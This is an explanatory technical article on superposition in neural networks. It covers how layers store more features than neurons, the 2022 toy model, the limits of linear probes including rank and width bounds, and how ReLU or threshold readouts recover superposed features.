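# Separating superposed features in neural networks with nonlinear and sparse decoding

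## How a layer stores more features than it has neurons

Superposition is a way for one layer of a neural network to store more properties of its input than the layer has neurons. A layer turns each input into a list of numbers, its activations, with one number per neuron. People who study the insides of trained networks would have an easier job if each neuron stood for one recognisable thing, say a curve or a dog's snout, and in some image models a fair number of neurons do. Many others do not. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) repeats an example that Olah and colleagues published in 2017, a neuron that responds to two types of animal faces and also to car bodies. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is polysemantic. (Neuroscientists usually speak of mixed selectivity.)

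The best-known explanation of such neurons is superposition, in which the layer has too few neurons to give each property its own, so the properties share neurons. If that is right, reading one neuron at a time will not recover the stored properties, and separating them requires further calculation. Which kind of calculation is enough depends on how the layer stores them.

### Features and directions

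A feature is a property of the input whose value a network may store, such as "the text is in French". The value can be yes or no (1 or 0) or a matter of degree. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, count any function from texts to numbers as a feature, so features exist whether or not a given model stores them. This definition is convenient for proofs but rather loose for other purposes. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, compared a similar definition with two narrower ones: properties that people can understand, and properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They leaned towards the last but did not commit to it, and acknowledged that it is slightly circular.

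Suppose that a layer has m neurons and that there are n features, at most k of them nonzero on any one input. Write f for the list of feature values. Each feature i has a feature direction wᵢ, a vector of m numbers that gives the amount one unit of the feature adds to each neuron. The activation vector h is then a weighted sum:

h = Wf = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ

The columns of the matrix W are the feature directions. The linear representation hypothesis says that real activations approximately have this form. A standard example is word embeddings (vectors that stand for words), where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen". Only the step from f to h is linear under this hypothesis. The features themselves can be complicated functions of the text's characters, such as whether the text is in French.

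### Mixed neurons without superposition

A layer with two neurons can store two features, f₁ and f₂, along the directions w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1). Each neuron then carries one feature, so neither is polysemantic. If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, to w₁ = (1, 1)/√2 and w₂ = (−1, 1)/√2, the neurons hold (f₁ − f₂)/√2 and (f₁ + f₂)/√2, so each responds to both features. The directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere with each other, and adding the two activations and dividing by √2 gives back f₁ exactly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), uses this example to argue for defining superposition by feature directions, because a rotation changes what the neurons respond to but not the angles between directions.

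Whether to expect rotations like this in practice depends on whether the architecture gives the neuron axes a special role. A word embedding does not. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could apply any invertible transformation to the vectors, undo it in the weights that follow, and have an identical model, so features have no reason to line up with the coordinates. Where each neuron's value passes through its own nonlinear function, the neuron axes are special, and this encourages features to align with them to some extent. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, notes that a network can still store features as combinations of neurons there. It adds that noise during training, such as dropout (the random silencing of neurons), may favour redundant copies that end up sharing neurons. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that some neurons look mixed because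 their inputs share a word form. For example, a neuron that fires on "bank" seems to combine money with rivers when it may just be responding to the word.

Mixed (polysemantic) neurons can also arise by chance, even when there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, studied small autoencoders (networks that learn to reproduce their own input) with at least as many neurons as features. Because the weights start out random, each feature happens to be connected most strongly to one neuron. A penalty that favours sparse activations then makes large weights grow and small ones shrink, until a single neuron carries the feature. Two given features start with the same most strongly connected neuron with probability 1/m, where m is the number of neurons. If their weights on it have the same sign, interference causes one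 of the features to lose its connection to that neuron. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU at the output, which replaces negative numbers with zero, prevents the features from interfering with each other, and the neuron remains polysemantic permanently.

With n features and m neurons, there are about n²/2 pairs of features, and half of the collisions are harmless, so about n²/(4m) neurons should end up mixed. This gives 64 mixed neurons for 256 features in 256 neurons, and 4 for the same features in 4,096 neurons. Simulations over this range agreed fairly well with the formula. However, every training input contained exactly one feature, so two features on the same neuron never appeared together. The effect may well shrink on data where they do.

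Researchers disagree about how much of the mixing in real networks comes from superposition. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, attributes the mixed neurons of an early image model to architecture and weak tools. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, find that a language-model neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases.

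### The toy model of 2022

The idea behind superposition is older than its present name in interpretability. Neuroscientists had long discussed distributed codes, and mathematicians studying compressed sensing had worked out when a mostly-zero list of numbers can be recovered after being compressed into a shorter one. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge both lines of work. They demonstrated superposition in a network small enough to inspect, and most later work starts from that network.

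Their network is an autoencoder with a narrow middle layer. Its input is the feature list f itself, which the experimenters make up: each feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The middle layer holds h = Wf, and the output is

f̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

where b is a list of adjustable offsets (biases), one per feature. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss

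L = Σᵢ Iᵢ (fᵢ − f̂ᵢ)²

summed over inputs, where Iᵢ is the importance that the experimenters assign to feature i.

When a model with two neurons is trained on five features of different importance, the number it stores depends on how sparse the features are. When they are dense, the model gives the two most important features perpendicular directions and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity it stores four, in two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stores all five, arranged as a pentagon. With m neurons, a control model without the ReLU stores only the m most important features at any sparsity.

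The loss explains the difference. For the linear model it behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} Iⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

The left-hand sum falls when a feature gets a direction of full length. The right-hand sum penalizes interference, which is the contribution of other active features to the reading of one feature. In a linear model, this penalty always outweighs the benefit of storing more than m features. With the ReLU, and a single active feature at full strength, the interference penalty becomes Iⱼ ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ + bⱼ)². A negative overlap then adds nothing to the loss, and with a slightly negative bias, neither does a small positive overlap. The remaining interference comes mainly from several features being active at once, which is rare when features are sparse.

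The shapes turned out to be surprisingly regular. In a larger model, with 400 equally important features and 30 neurons, Elhage and colleagues measured the share of a dimension that each feature gets:

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ·wⱼ)²

Here ŵᵢ is wᵢ rescaled to length 1. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, and a member of an opposite pair scores 1/2. The scores clustered at a few fractions: 3/4 for four features in a tetrahedron, 2/3 for a triangle, 1/2 for pairs, 2/5 for a pentagon, and 3/8 for an eight-cornered solid called a square antiprism. Several such shapes can sit in one layer at right angles to each other, so a feature interferes only with the others in its own shape. Shapes can change abruptly. When one feature of a pentagon becomes about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the pentagon collapses into two opposite pairs and the layer stops representing the rare feature.

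A feature that drops out has a direction of length zero, so it leaves no trace in h for a decoder to recover. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) found the same pattern in a different toy model: important features get their own dimension, less important ones share, and the least important disappear. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes the pattern using r, the effective number of features that the model represents. If r ≤ m, all the represented features can be at right angles. If r is between m and n, directions overlap and some features are still lost. The layer represents every feature only when r = n.

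It is unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Elhage and colleagues thought the geometry looked "too elegant to be true" and suspected that part of it was peculiar to their setup, and most of their experiments used independent features. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of autoencoder on real text, with 10,000 features that each recorded whether a given word occurs in a passage. Words that tend to occur together got similar directions, and their interference was partly useful. For example, "December" helps the model reconstruct "Christmas". With only 200 neurons, the directions formed clusters of related words, and with 1,000 neurons the months formed a circle. So the 2022 account, which treats interference as noise for the ReLU to filter out, holds for sparse, unrelated features but is incomplete for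 correlated ones.

### A definition that a readout can pass or fail

Prieto and colleagues also supply a definition, which Shi and colleagues adopt. A set of features is in superposition if it meets two conditions.

- Overlap: for every feature i in the set there is another feature j in the set with wᵢ·wⱼ ≠ 0.
- Recoverability: one map ψ from activations to feature values recovers every feature in the set with a score R² of at least 1 − ε, where ε is a tolerance fixed in advance.

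The score for feature i is

Rᵢ² = 1 − E[(fᵢ − ψ(h)ᵢ)²] / Var(fᵢ)

where E is the average over inputs and Var(fᵢ) is the variance of the feature. Perfect recovery scores 1. Always answering with the feature's average value scores 0.

The rotated pair from earlier does not meet the overlap condition, even though its neurons look mixed. Two independent, identically distributed features that share a direction fail the recoverability condition. The layer holds only their sum, so the best possible estimate of either feature is half that sum, which has an R² of 1/2. Because R² is an average over the data, a readout can pass despite large errors on some rare inputs, and the same W can pass on one kind of data and fail on another. The definition also covers sets with fewer features than neurons, but the interesting case is more features than neurons (n > m), which makes some overlap unavoidable.

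The definition of recoverability allows any function ψ. Prieto and colleagues call it linear superposition when a linear ψ can recover a feature within the tolerance, and non-linear superposition when only a nonlinear ψ can.

### Linear representation is not linear access

For some years the literature treated representing features linearly as equivalent to making them linearly accessible. Elhage and colleagues wrote that "Linear representations make features 'linearly accessible'" because "a neuron in the next layer can 'select [the feature]'". Garg and colleagues quote this passage as an example of treating the two as equivalent, and show that they differ.

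Linear representation is a statement about how h is made: h = Wf. Linear access is a statement about how to get f back. It requires, for each feature, a probe vector vᵢ such that the weighted sum vᵢ·h comes within ε of fᵢ on every admissible input. Substituting for h gives

vᵢ·h = (vᵢ·wᵢ) fᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} (vᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ

and the sum on the right is interference. To keep it small, a probe should be nearly at right angles to the other features' directions. The directions need not be at right angles to each other. With w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart, the probes v₁ = (1, −1) and v₂ = (0, 1) read both features perfectly.

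That trick fails when n exceeds m. Perfect probes would make the n-by-n matrix of products vᵢ·wⱼ the identity, which has rank n, but a matrix built from vectors of m numbers has rank at most m, so every choice of probes leaves some interference. Whether the interference is tolerable depends on k, the number of features active together. The width that a linear readout needs grows much faster with k than the width that suffices for a nonlinear one.

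*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) distinguishes features that a weighted sum can read with small error on every input from features that are only linearly separable. For a linearly separable feature, some weighted sum and cutoff put the inputs with the feature on one side and the rest on the other, but the margin may be arbitrarily thin. The difference affects what the next layer can compute. If two features can be read with small error, a layer can use two neurons to make "both are present" and "at least one is present" readable with small error too. If the features are only linearly separable, there may be no layer that makes these combinations even linearly separable. A third, looser definition uses one ReLU neuron to read each feature and requires only that the expected error over the data be small.

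### Readouts, reconstruction maps and three questions

The word "decoder" has two opposite meanings in this literature. Theory papers use it for any map from activations to feature values. Papers on sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to describe activations as sums of a few directions each, use it for the half that turns a hidden code with few nonzero numbers back into activations. The other half, which practitioners call the encoder, is a decoder in the theorists' sense, and Shi and colleagues classify it as one. "Readout" is a less ambiguous term for any map from activations to feature values, and "reconstruction map" for the map from an autoencoder's hidden code back to activations. In the 2022 toy model, the output half is a readout, because the model's inputs and outputs are features and its middle layer holds the activations.

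Three questions about superposed features need separate evidence:

- Can a readout recover a feature's value when its direction is known?
- Can a method learn the directions from activations alone?
- Does the network use what the method recovers?

In a toy model, W is known, and mathematics can answer many of the questions about readouts. A trained network comes without a list of its features, so the directions have to be estimated from data. Accurate values do not guarantee correct directions, since different sets of directions can account for the same activations. Even a correct direction leaves open what the network does with it. Testing whether the network uses a feature takes an intervention, such as removing the feature and checking whether the output changes as the claim predicts. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a finer scale of six levels, from mere presence in h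 to a faithful account of the computation, and warn that one level does not necessarily imply the next.

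## What a linear probe can and cannot read

A linear probe is the simplest readout in common use. It computes a weighted sum of a layer's neuron activations and usually adds a constant. Researchers fit the weights on labelled examples. To detect French, for instance, they record the layer's activations on a few thousand texts, label which texts are in French, and find the weights that best predict the label. The limits of a linear probe are easiest to see when the feature directions are known and data are unlimited, because then only the probe's form limits its accuracy.

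### The rank limit

A linear probe's reading of feature i is the sum of a signal, (vᵢ·wᵢ) fᵢ, and interference, Σ_{j≠i} (vᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ. The probe's constant term can cancel the average of the interference but not its variation. The overlaps form a square matrix M, with Mᵢⱼ = vᵢ·wⱼ, whose rank is at most m, the number of neurons. When there are more features than neurons, M therefore cannot be the identity, so linear probes cannot read every feature at full strength without interference.

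Suppose that the features are uncorrelated and that each has variance σ². With the best constant, the expected squared error for feature i is

σ² [ (1 − Mᵢᵢ)² + Σ_{j≠i} Mᵢⱼ² ]

The bracket is a squared distance, namely the one between row i of M and the list eᵢ that has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Changing the probe moves row i around, but only within a restricted region, because row i is always a weighted sum of the m rows of W. Such sums fill a flat subspace of at most m dimensions inside the n-dimensional space of feature lists. The point of the subspace nearest to eᵢ is its perpendicular projection. If P is the matrix that carries out this projection, a squared distance of 1 − Pᵢᵢ remains, and therefore

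Rᵢ² ≤ Pᵢᵢ

The diagonal entries of a projection matrix add up to the dimension of the subspace it projects onto, which is at most m here. So the R² scores of all n features sum to at most m, and their average is at most m/n. Shi and colleagues reach the same limit by asking how well a matrix of rank m can approximate the identity matrix.

The limit applies to the total R² across all features. With 100 neurons and 1,000 features, 100 features can have an R² of 1 and the other 900 an R² of 0, or every feature can have an R² of 0.1. The limit does not depend on sparsity, so making features rarer does not raise it. The assumption of equal variances is only a convenience, because rescaling a feature does not change its R². One can first rescale all the features to the same variance and adjust the lengths of their directions to match.

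The m/n benchmark assumes that the features are uncorrelated. If 1,000 features vary in only 100 independent combinations, a layer of 100 neurons can store those combinations and a linear readout can recover every feature exactly. More generally, Prieto and colleagues point out that the smallest possible total error is the variance left over after keeping the m directions in which the feature list varies most. The features of real text are certainly correlated, so m/n is not a ceiling for language models.

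### A thousand features in a hundred neurons

Suppose, for example, that a layer of m = 100 neurons represents n = 1,000 independent features, each on with probability 0.01 and equal to 1 when on. Each feature has a random direction of length 1 in the layer, and the probe reads it along that direction, so vᵢ = wᵢ.

The signal is then exactly fᵢ. The overlap of two random directions in 100 dimensions averages zero and has variance 1/100. There are 999 other features, each on 1% of the time, so the interference has variance

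999 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.1

and a standard deviation of about 0.32. When the feature is off, the reading scatters around 0 by that amount. When it is on, the reading scatters around 1.

A cutoff of 0.5, halfway between the two centres, lies 0.5/0.316 ≈ 1.58 standard deviations from each. If the scatter is normal, about 94.3% of readings for active features fall above the cutoff, as do about 5.7% of readings for inactive ones. If inactive features greatly outnumber active ones, even that 5.7% can produce more false positives than true positives.

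| On an average input | Above the cutoff | Below the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 10 active features | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| 990 inactive features | 56 | 934 |

About 66 features appear to be on, but only 9.4 of them (about 14%) are. A list of an input's features based on this readout would be mostly wrong, even though it would include nearly every feature present.

This readout has an R² of about −9, because its squared error is about 0.1 while the variance of a feature is only 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. Always predicting 0.01 would score better. Dividing the readout by 11 and adjusting the constant raises R² to about 0.09, just under the limit of 0.1. Applying the same change to the cutoff leaves the flagged features exactly the same as before.

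Shi and colleagues generalize this comparison. When unit-length feature directions are spread as evenly as possible, reading each feature along its own direction produces n/m times the squared error of the best linear readout. The best readout then uses the same directions, shrunk by a factor of n/m. For other arrangements, the best probes point in different directions from the features.

Detection improves faster with layer width than one would expect from the R² limit. At 400 neurons, the standard deviation of the interference falls to 0.16, and the same cutoff produces only one or two false alarms per input, compared with ten active features. The average R² still cannot exceed 0.4.

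### The width that uniform accuracy needs

Instead of averaging over data, one can ask for a guarantee. Garg and colleagues require every reading to come within ε of the true value on every input with at most k active features, whatever values between −1 and 1 those features take. The designer may choose both the feature directions and the probes. Garg and colleagues proved that a width of order

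k² log n / ε²

is enough, and that for a fixed ε no design can manage with a width below order

(k² / log k) · log(n/k)

The two bounds nearly match, so the necessary width grows roughly with the square of the number of active features. Methods that solve for the active features on each input need a width of only order k log(n/k). The lower bound requires ε to exceed √5·k^{3/2}/√n, which is a mild condition when there are very many features and few of them are active.

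The proof that this width is enough uses random directions, each a vector of m random signs scaled to length 1. The overlap of two such directions is an average of m random signs, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that its size exceeds μ by 2·exp(−mμ²/2). There are about n²/2 pairs, so once m is larger than 4 ln n / μ², some choice of signs keeps every overlap at or below μ. *On the structure of low-rank matrices that approximate the identity matrix* (Malykhin, 2024) quotes the same bound solved for μ, which says that n directions in m dimensions can keep all their overlaps below 2√(ln n / m). When each feature is read along its own direction, at most k active features interfere, each by at most μ, so setting μ = ε/k keeps the total interference within ε.

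For a fixed k and ε, the number of features this construction can store grows exponentially with the width of the layer. With k = 10 and ε = 0.5, a million features need about 22,000 neurons. Squaring the number of features to a trillion only doubles the width, to about 44,000.

The lower bound is harder, because it has to cover every possible choice of probes. A probe can be chosen to avoid a direction that overlaps its own, so showing that some feature directions must overlap isn't enough. Garg and colleagues work with the table M instead. If a design meets the requirement, switching on feature i alone shows that Mᵢᵢ is at least 1 − ε. Row i also can't have 2k other entries larger than ε/k in size. If it did, at least k of them would have the same sign, and switching on those k features while i stayed off would push the reading of i more than ε away from zero.

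A layer that is too narrow forces such a row to exist. The argument starts from a theorem that Alon, in *Perturbed identity matrices have high rank*, explains and applies. If a matrix with r rows and r columns has ones on its diagonal and no entry larger than δ elsewhere, its rank is at least of order

log r / (δ² log(1/δ))

Restricting M to any r features gives a smaller matrix whose rank is also at most m. When δ is near ε/k, the theorem requires a rank of order (k²/log k)·log r. If m is below that, every group of r features contains a pair with a large overlap.

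We still need to get from one pair per group to 2k large entries in a single row. In a graph with a dot for each feature and a line between any two features with a large overlap, every group of r dots contains a line. By Turán's theorem, such a graph has at least about n²/(2r) − n/2 lines, which is 2kn when r = n/(4k + 1). Each line corresponds to at least one large entry in one of the n rows, so some row has at least 2k large entries. This contradicts the first step, so m cannot be that small.

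Alon's own theorem has a short proof. In a symmetric matrix with ones on the diagonal, the eigenvalues add up to r. If only d of them are nonzero, their squares add up to at least r²/d. The same sum of squares equals the sum of all squared entries, which is at most r + r(r − 1)δ². Together these give

d ≥ r / (1 + (r − 1)δ²)

This inequality is strong when δ is below 1/√r, but for larger δ it gives only about 1/δ², without the factor log r. Alon therefore raises every entry to a power t, which leaves the ones unchanged and shrinks the small entries to δᵗ. The rank rises to at most the number of ways to choose t items from d kinds with repetition. Choosing t so that δᵗ is about 1/√r makes the simple inequality strong again, and solving for d gives the theorem.

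*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies these formulas to a million features with 100 active at once. It gives about 920 dimensions for nonlinear recovery and about 20,000 for linear recovery, and places a typical hidden size of 4,096 between the two. The figures illustrate the growth rates well, but they leave out unknown constants. They also lie outside the range of the lower bound, which would require ε to exceed 2.2 with these numbers, although a readout that always answers zero is never wrong by more than 1. The random construction does not help either, because at ε = 0.5 it would take about 2.2 million neurons, more than one per feature. So the theorem does not settle whether a layer of 4,096 neurons can give linear access to a million features when 100 are active.

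### Why exponentially many features can have tiny R² scores

The design with a million features and 22,000 neurons seems to contradict the rank limit. It reads every feature to within 0.5 when at most ten are active, but the limit caps the average R² at about 0.022 if the features are unrelated.

Both statements are true because they refer to error on different scales. Suppose that each input has exactly ten active features of value 1, chosen at random, which makes the features practically uncorrelated. A given feature is then on for one input in 100,000, and its variance is about 0.00001. The interference in its reading has a standard deviation of about 0.02. That is negligible compared with the gap between 0 and 1, so a cutoff at 0.5 makes no mistakes. But the variance of the interference is about 45 times the feature's variance, so the R² is about −44.

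The theorem bounds absolute error, whereas R² compares the error with how much the feature varies. A rare feature varies so little that always answering "off" already gives a low squared error. If the feature is on for one input in 100,000, small errors on the 99,999 other inputs add more squared error in total than a correct answer on the remaining input can remove. The appropriate measure depends on the use. A later neuron that has to react when the feature appears needs a clear gap between on and off, while an analyst who wants to estimate the feature's value with low average squared error over the data needs a good R².

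### Probes and features can point in different directions

A probe that avoids interference can point in a different direction from the feature it reads. In the earlier example with w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (1, 1), the perfect probe for the first feature, (1, −1), is 45 degrees away from w₁.

Neuroscientists encountered this problem in brain recordings. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with the same numbers. One channel records a signal plus a disturbance, such as the heartbeat, and the other records only the disturbance. The best readout subtracts the second channel from the first, so both channels get weights of equal size even though the second contains none of the signal. A surgeon who used the weights to locate the source of the signal could therefore operate in the wrong place.

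In their second, more extreme example, two groups of recordings differ on average only in the first channel, but noise links the two channels. The best linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2), so the uninformative channel gets twice the weight of the informative one. Multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the recordings turns them into (1, 0), the direction in which the groups actually differ. The same correction works for a layer of neurons with uncorrelated features, where the covariance of the activations with fᵢ is wᵢ times the variance of fᵢ. A least-squares probe is this vector multiplied by the inverse covariance of the activations, so multiplying the probe by the covariance of the activations recovers the direction of wᵢ.

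Garg and colleagues show how far apart the two directions can be. They start from nearly perpendicular vectors u₁, …, uₙ and two further vectors a and b, nearly perpendicular to all of these and to each other, and set

wᵢ = uᵢ + λa and vᵢ = uᵢ + λb

The large shared parts make the feature directions similar to one another, and the probes similar to one another, but a and b hardly overlap, so the products vᵢ·wⱼ remain close to uᵢ·uⱼ. With λ = 3, any two features are about 26 degrees apart, while each feature is about 84 degrees from its own probe. The readout still works, but it needs a wider layer because the shared parts also magnify any small leftover overlaps. Such arrangements require long vectors, because if every wᵢ and vᵢ has length at most 1 and the readings are accurate, each probe has to lie close to its feature's direction.

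Different probing methods can find different directions for the same label in a language model. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) examines cases in which Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, follows either the system's instructions or the user's. It fits directions to this label in several ways, including logistic regression, which looks for the best classifying weights, and the difference of means, which subtracts the average activation of one group from that of the other. Both methods separate the groups cleanly, but the average cosine between their directions is 0.069, which corresponds to an angle of about 86 degrees.

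Part of the reason is that the methods estimate different things. For an on/off feature that is independent of the others, the difference of means is exactly wᵢ, because the other features' contributions average out. A classifier fits a boundary between the groups. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) describes the effect as a shear, in which tilting a second feature's direction leaves the first feature's direction unchanged but rotates the boundary between the first feature's two values. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) describes how the direction found by logistic regression tilts away from the truth direction in this way to reduce interference from another feature.

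The distinction matters when someone wants to change a feature, not just read it. In the two-neuron example, adding w₁ to the activations raises the first feature by 1 and leaves the second alone, while adding the probe (1, −1) raises the first by 2 and lowers the second by 1. *The Geometry of Truth* tested both kinds of direction on LLaMA-2-13B, using probes trained on statements about cities. Adding the difference-of-means direction moved the model's output on false statements about Spanish words 77% of the way to its output on true ones, compared with 13% for the logistic-regression direction. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, the two directions had nearly the same effect (58% and 55%).

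A probe can also go astray for a more mundane reason, which is noise in the fitting. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, fitted linear probes for a person's year of birth to 8,000 prompts in Llama-2-7B. They work out the weight that least squares gives to each independent direction of variation in the activations:

weight = covariance with the target / (variance along the direction + λ/N)

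Here N is the number of examples and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, a direction in which the activations barely vary has a tiny denominator, so a chance covariance with the target can give it a huge weight. The unpenalized probe fitted the data best but lay 84.7 degrees from the direction that a separate search had found most effective at changing the model's answer. Swapping activations along the probe between two people had no useful effect. With a well-chosen penalty, the angle fell to 26.3 degrees and the swaps worked about as well as swaps along the direction the search had found.

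Testing on held-out examples identified the bad probe in Llama, but not in a small transformer that Emneby and colleagues also studied. In the small transformer, the unpenalized probe predicted held-out examples better than the penalized one, but intervening along its direction had almost no effect on the output. Emneby and colleagues chose the penalty by its effect on interventions, so their result does not show that choosing it by accuracy, as is usual, would find a usable direction.

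### When features that always occur together come apart

Training data may not determine a probe's weights, and more data of the same kind would not help. Suppose features 1 and 2 are either both on or both off in every training example. Any probe v with v·(w₁ + w₂) = 1 then reads feature 1 perfectly on the training data, which fix the sum of v·w₁ and v·w₂ but not their individual values. If w₁ and w₂ are at right angles and have length 1, the shortest such probe is (w₁ + w₂)/2. When the features later occur separately, this probe reads 0.5 for either one. The difference of means is w₁ + w₂, so it also gives the same reading for both features. This would happen even in a layer with plenty of neurons, so superposition isn't the cause.

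Superposition adds a subtler failure, which Barin-Pacela and colleagues illustrate with three features in two neurons. The training data contain features 1 and 2 together, and features 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. A small version with on/off values makes the mechanism visible. Let

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (0, 1), w₃ = (−1, −1)

The first neuron then equals f₁ − f₃. Features 1 and 3 never occur together in the training data, so there the neuron equals 1 whenever feature 1 is on and −1 whenever feature 3 is on, and a probe that reads only this neuron, with a cutoff at 0.5, identifies feature 1 without error. When both features are on, the neuron equals 0 and the probe misses feature 1. Feature 3 also interfered during training, but only when feature 1 was off, so lowering the neuron's value caused no errors.

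The activations still determine whether feature 1 is on, because all seven patterns with at most two active features give different activation vectors. A linear probe can even classify all seven correctly. With weights (2, −1) and the same cutoff, its output is at least 1 when feature 1 is on and at most 0 when it is off. The first probe failed because its training data never penalized the overlap with feature 3.

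When features can take any value between 0 and 1, better training data would not be enough to eliminate a linear probe's mistakes. For a probe that tests whether f₁ exceeds 0.5, the boundary between yes and no is the vertical line where the first neuron equals 0.5 as long as feature 3 is off. When features 1 and 3 are both active, the boundary is diagonal. No single straight line follows this bend, so every linear probe makes some mistakes, even though at most two features are active at a time and the activations determine their values. If the training data cover only one side of the bend, the boundary looks straight and the mistakes do not show up in the probe's score. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also measured such failures on unseen feature combinations in larger artificial data sets.

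Breaking up co-occurrences in the training data helps when a good linear probe exists. In the training sets of *The Geometry of Truth*, for example, true statements about cities pair a city with a closely associated country, so a probe could learn association instead of truth. The correlation reverses in negated statements ("is not in"). Probes trained on both kinds of statements generalized better on average, mostly because they did better on other negated statements.

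### What a low probe score means

If a probe scores badly even with plenty of varied data and careful fitting, no weighted sum of the layer's activations predicts the feature well on those data by that measure. This is much weaker than the claim that the layer does not store the feature. Shi and colleagues give the smallest counterexample, in which one neuron holds f₁ − f₂ and each feature is independently on with the same probability. The best linear readout has an R² of 1/2 for either feature, regardless of how rare they are. But when they are rare, the sign of the activation nearly always shows which one is on.

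It may be possible to find a feature's direction even when a linear probe for it scores low. In the layer with 1,000 features and 100 neurons, linear readouts can average an R² of at most 0.1. But because the features are independent, the difference between the layer's mean activations with the feature on and with it off still converges to the right direction. With 1,000 examples in which the feature is on, and many more in which it is off, the estimate would be within about 6 degrees. If the layer did not store the feature, the difference would shrink towards zero with more examples. A reliable difference combined with a low probe score is therefore evidence that the layer carries information about the feature, or about something correlated with it, that a weighted sum cannot separate from the rest.

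## What a ReLU or threshold adds to a linear readout

The simplest step beyond a linear readout is to pass each weighted sum through a fixed function, such as a ReLU or a threshold (which outputs 1 above a cutoff and 0 below it). Neurons in the next layer of a network do much the same, so these readouts also indicate what information the network could use in one step.

### Two features in one neuron

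The smallest case is again the neuron with value h = f₁ − f₂, where each feature independently equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The value h is 1 when only feature 1 is on, −1 when only feature 2 is on, and 0 when both or neither are on. Elhage and colleagues call two features with opposite directions an antipodal pair.

Each feature has variance σ² = p(1 − p). The covariance of f₁ with h is σ², and the variance of h is 2σ², so the best linear estimate is

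f̂₁ = p + h/2

and its R² is (σ²)² / (σ² · 2σ²) = 1/2 at every p. A good estimate of f₁ would have a slope of 1 where h is positive and 0 where h is negative. A straight line has only one slope, and 1/2 is the best compromise.

The pair ReLU(h), ReLU(−h) has the right slope on each side. It is correct on three of the four patterns and fails only when both features are on, because it then reports neither. This happens with probability p², so, as Shi and colleagues calculate, each feature has

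R² = 1 − p² / (p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

No readout can do much better when features are rare. The best possible readout differs only at h = 0, where it outputs p²/(p² + (1 − p)²), the probability that both features are on given h = 0.

| p | Best linear readout | ReLU pair | Best possible readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1/3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.889 | 0.890 |
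| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.990 | 0.990 |

The ReLU pair has a lower total squared error than a linear readout of the antipodal pair only when p < 1/3, because its error is 2p² and the linear readout's is p(1 − p). Storing only feature 1 and always guessing p for feature 2 also gives a total error of p(1 − p). Storing both features therefore doesn't reduce the total error with a linear readout, but it does with a ReLU when p < 1/3.

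Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on this problem with feature values between 0 and 1, varying the sparsity of the features and the importance of the second one. The networks either ignored one feature or stored both as an antipodal pair, and the best arrangement switched abruptly between the two. Cammarata also reads the positive and negative activations of a language model's neurons separately.

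Graded values make the antipodal pair harder to read. If f₁ = 0.6 and f₂ = 0.3, the neuron has the same value as when f₁ = 0.3 and f₂ = 0. When two allowed patterns produce the same activation vector, they form a collision, and no readout can decode both correctly. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, describe this collision and measure how well features can be detected in networks that store 16 features in four neurons, with two of the features in opposite directions. Each feature is present 10% of the time, with a strength between 0.2 and 1. For one member of the pair, the ReLU output ranked a random input containing the feature above a random input without it about 85% of the time. The errors include some caused by interference from the other 14 features.

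### Three features in a plane

Two neurons can store three features along directions 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

Any two of these directions have an overlap of −1/2. If only feature 1 is active, with value t, the readings along the three directions are t, −t/2 and −t/2. A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero and leaves t unchanged, so the readout recovers any single active feature exactly, whatever its strength.

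Two active features weaken each other's readings. If features 1 and 2 both equal 1, the readings are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so the ReLU keeps the right features but at half their true values. If feature 1 equals 1 and feature 2 equals 0.4, the readings are 0.8, −0.1 and −0.7, and the ReLU sets feature 2 to zero. This happens to the weaker of two active features whenever its value is at most half that of the stronger.

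Adding the same amount to all three features doesn't change h, because their contributions cancel. If all three are equally active, h is therefore zero, as it is when no feature is active. Shi and colleagues note that no readout can distinguish these inputs.

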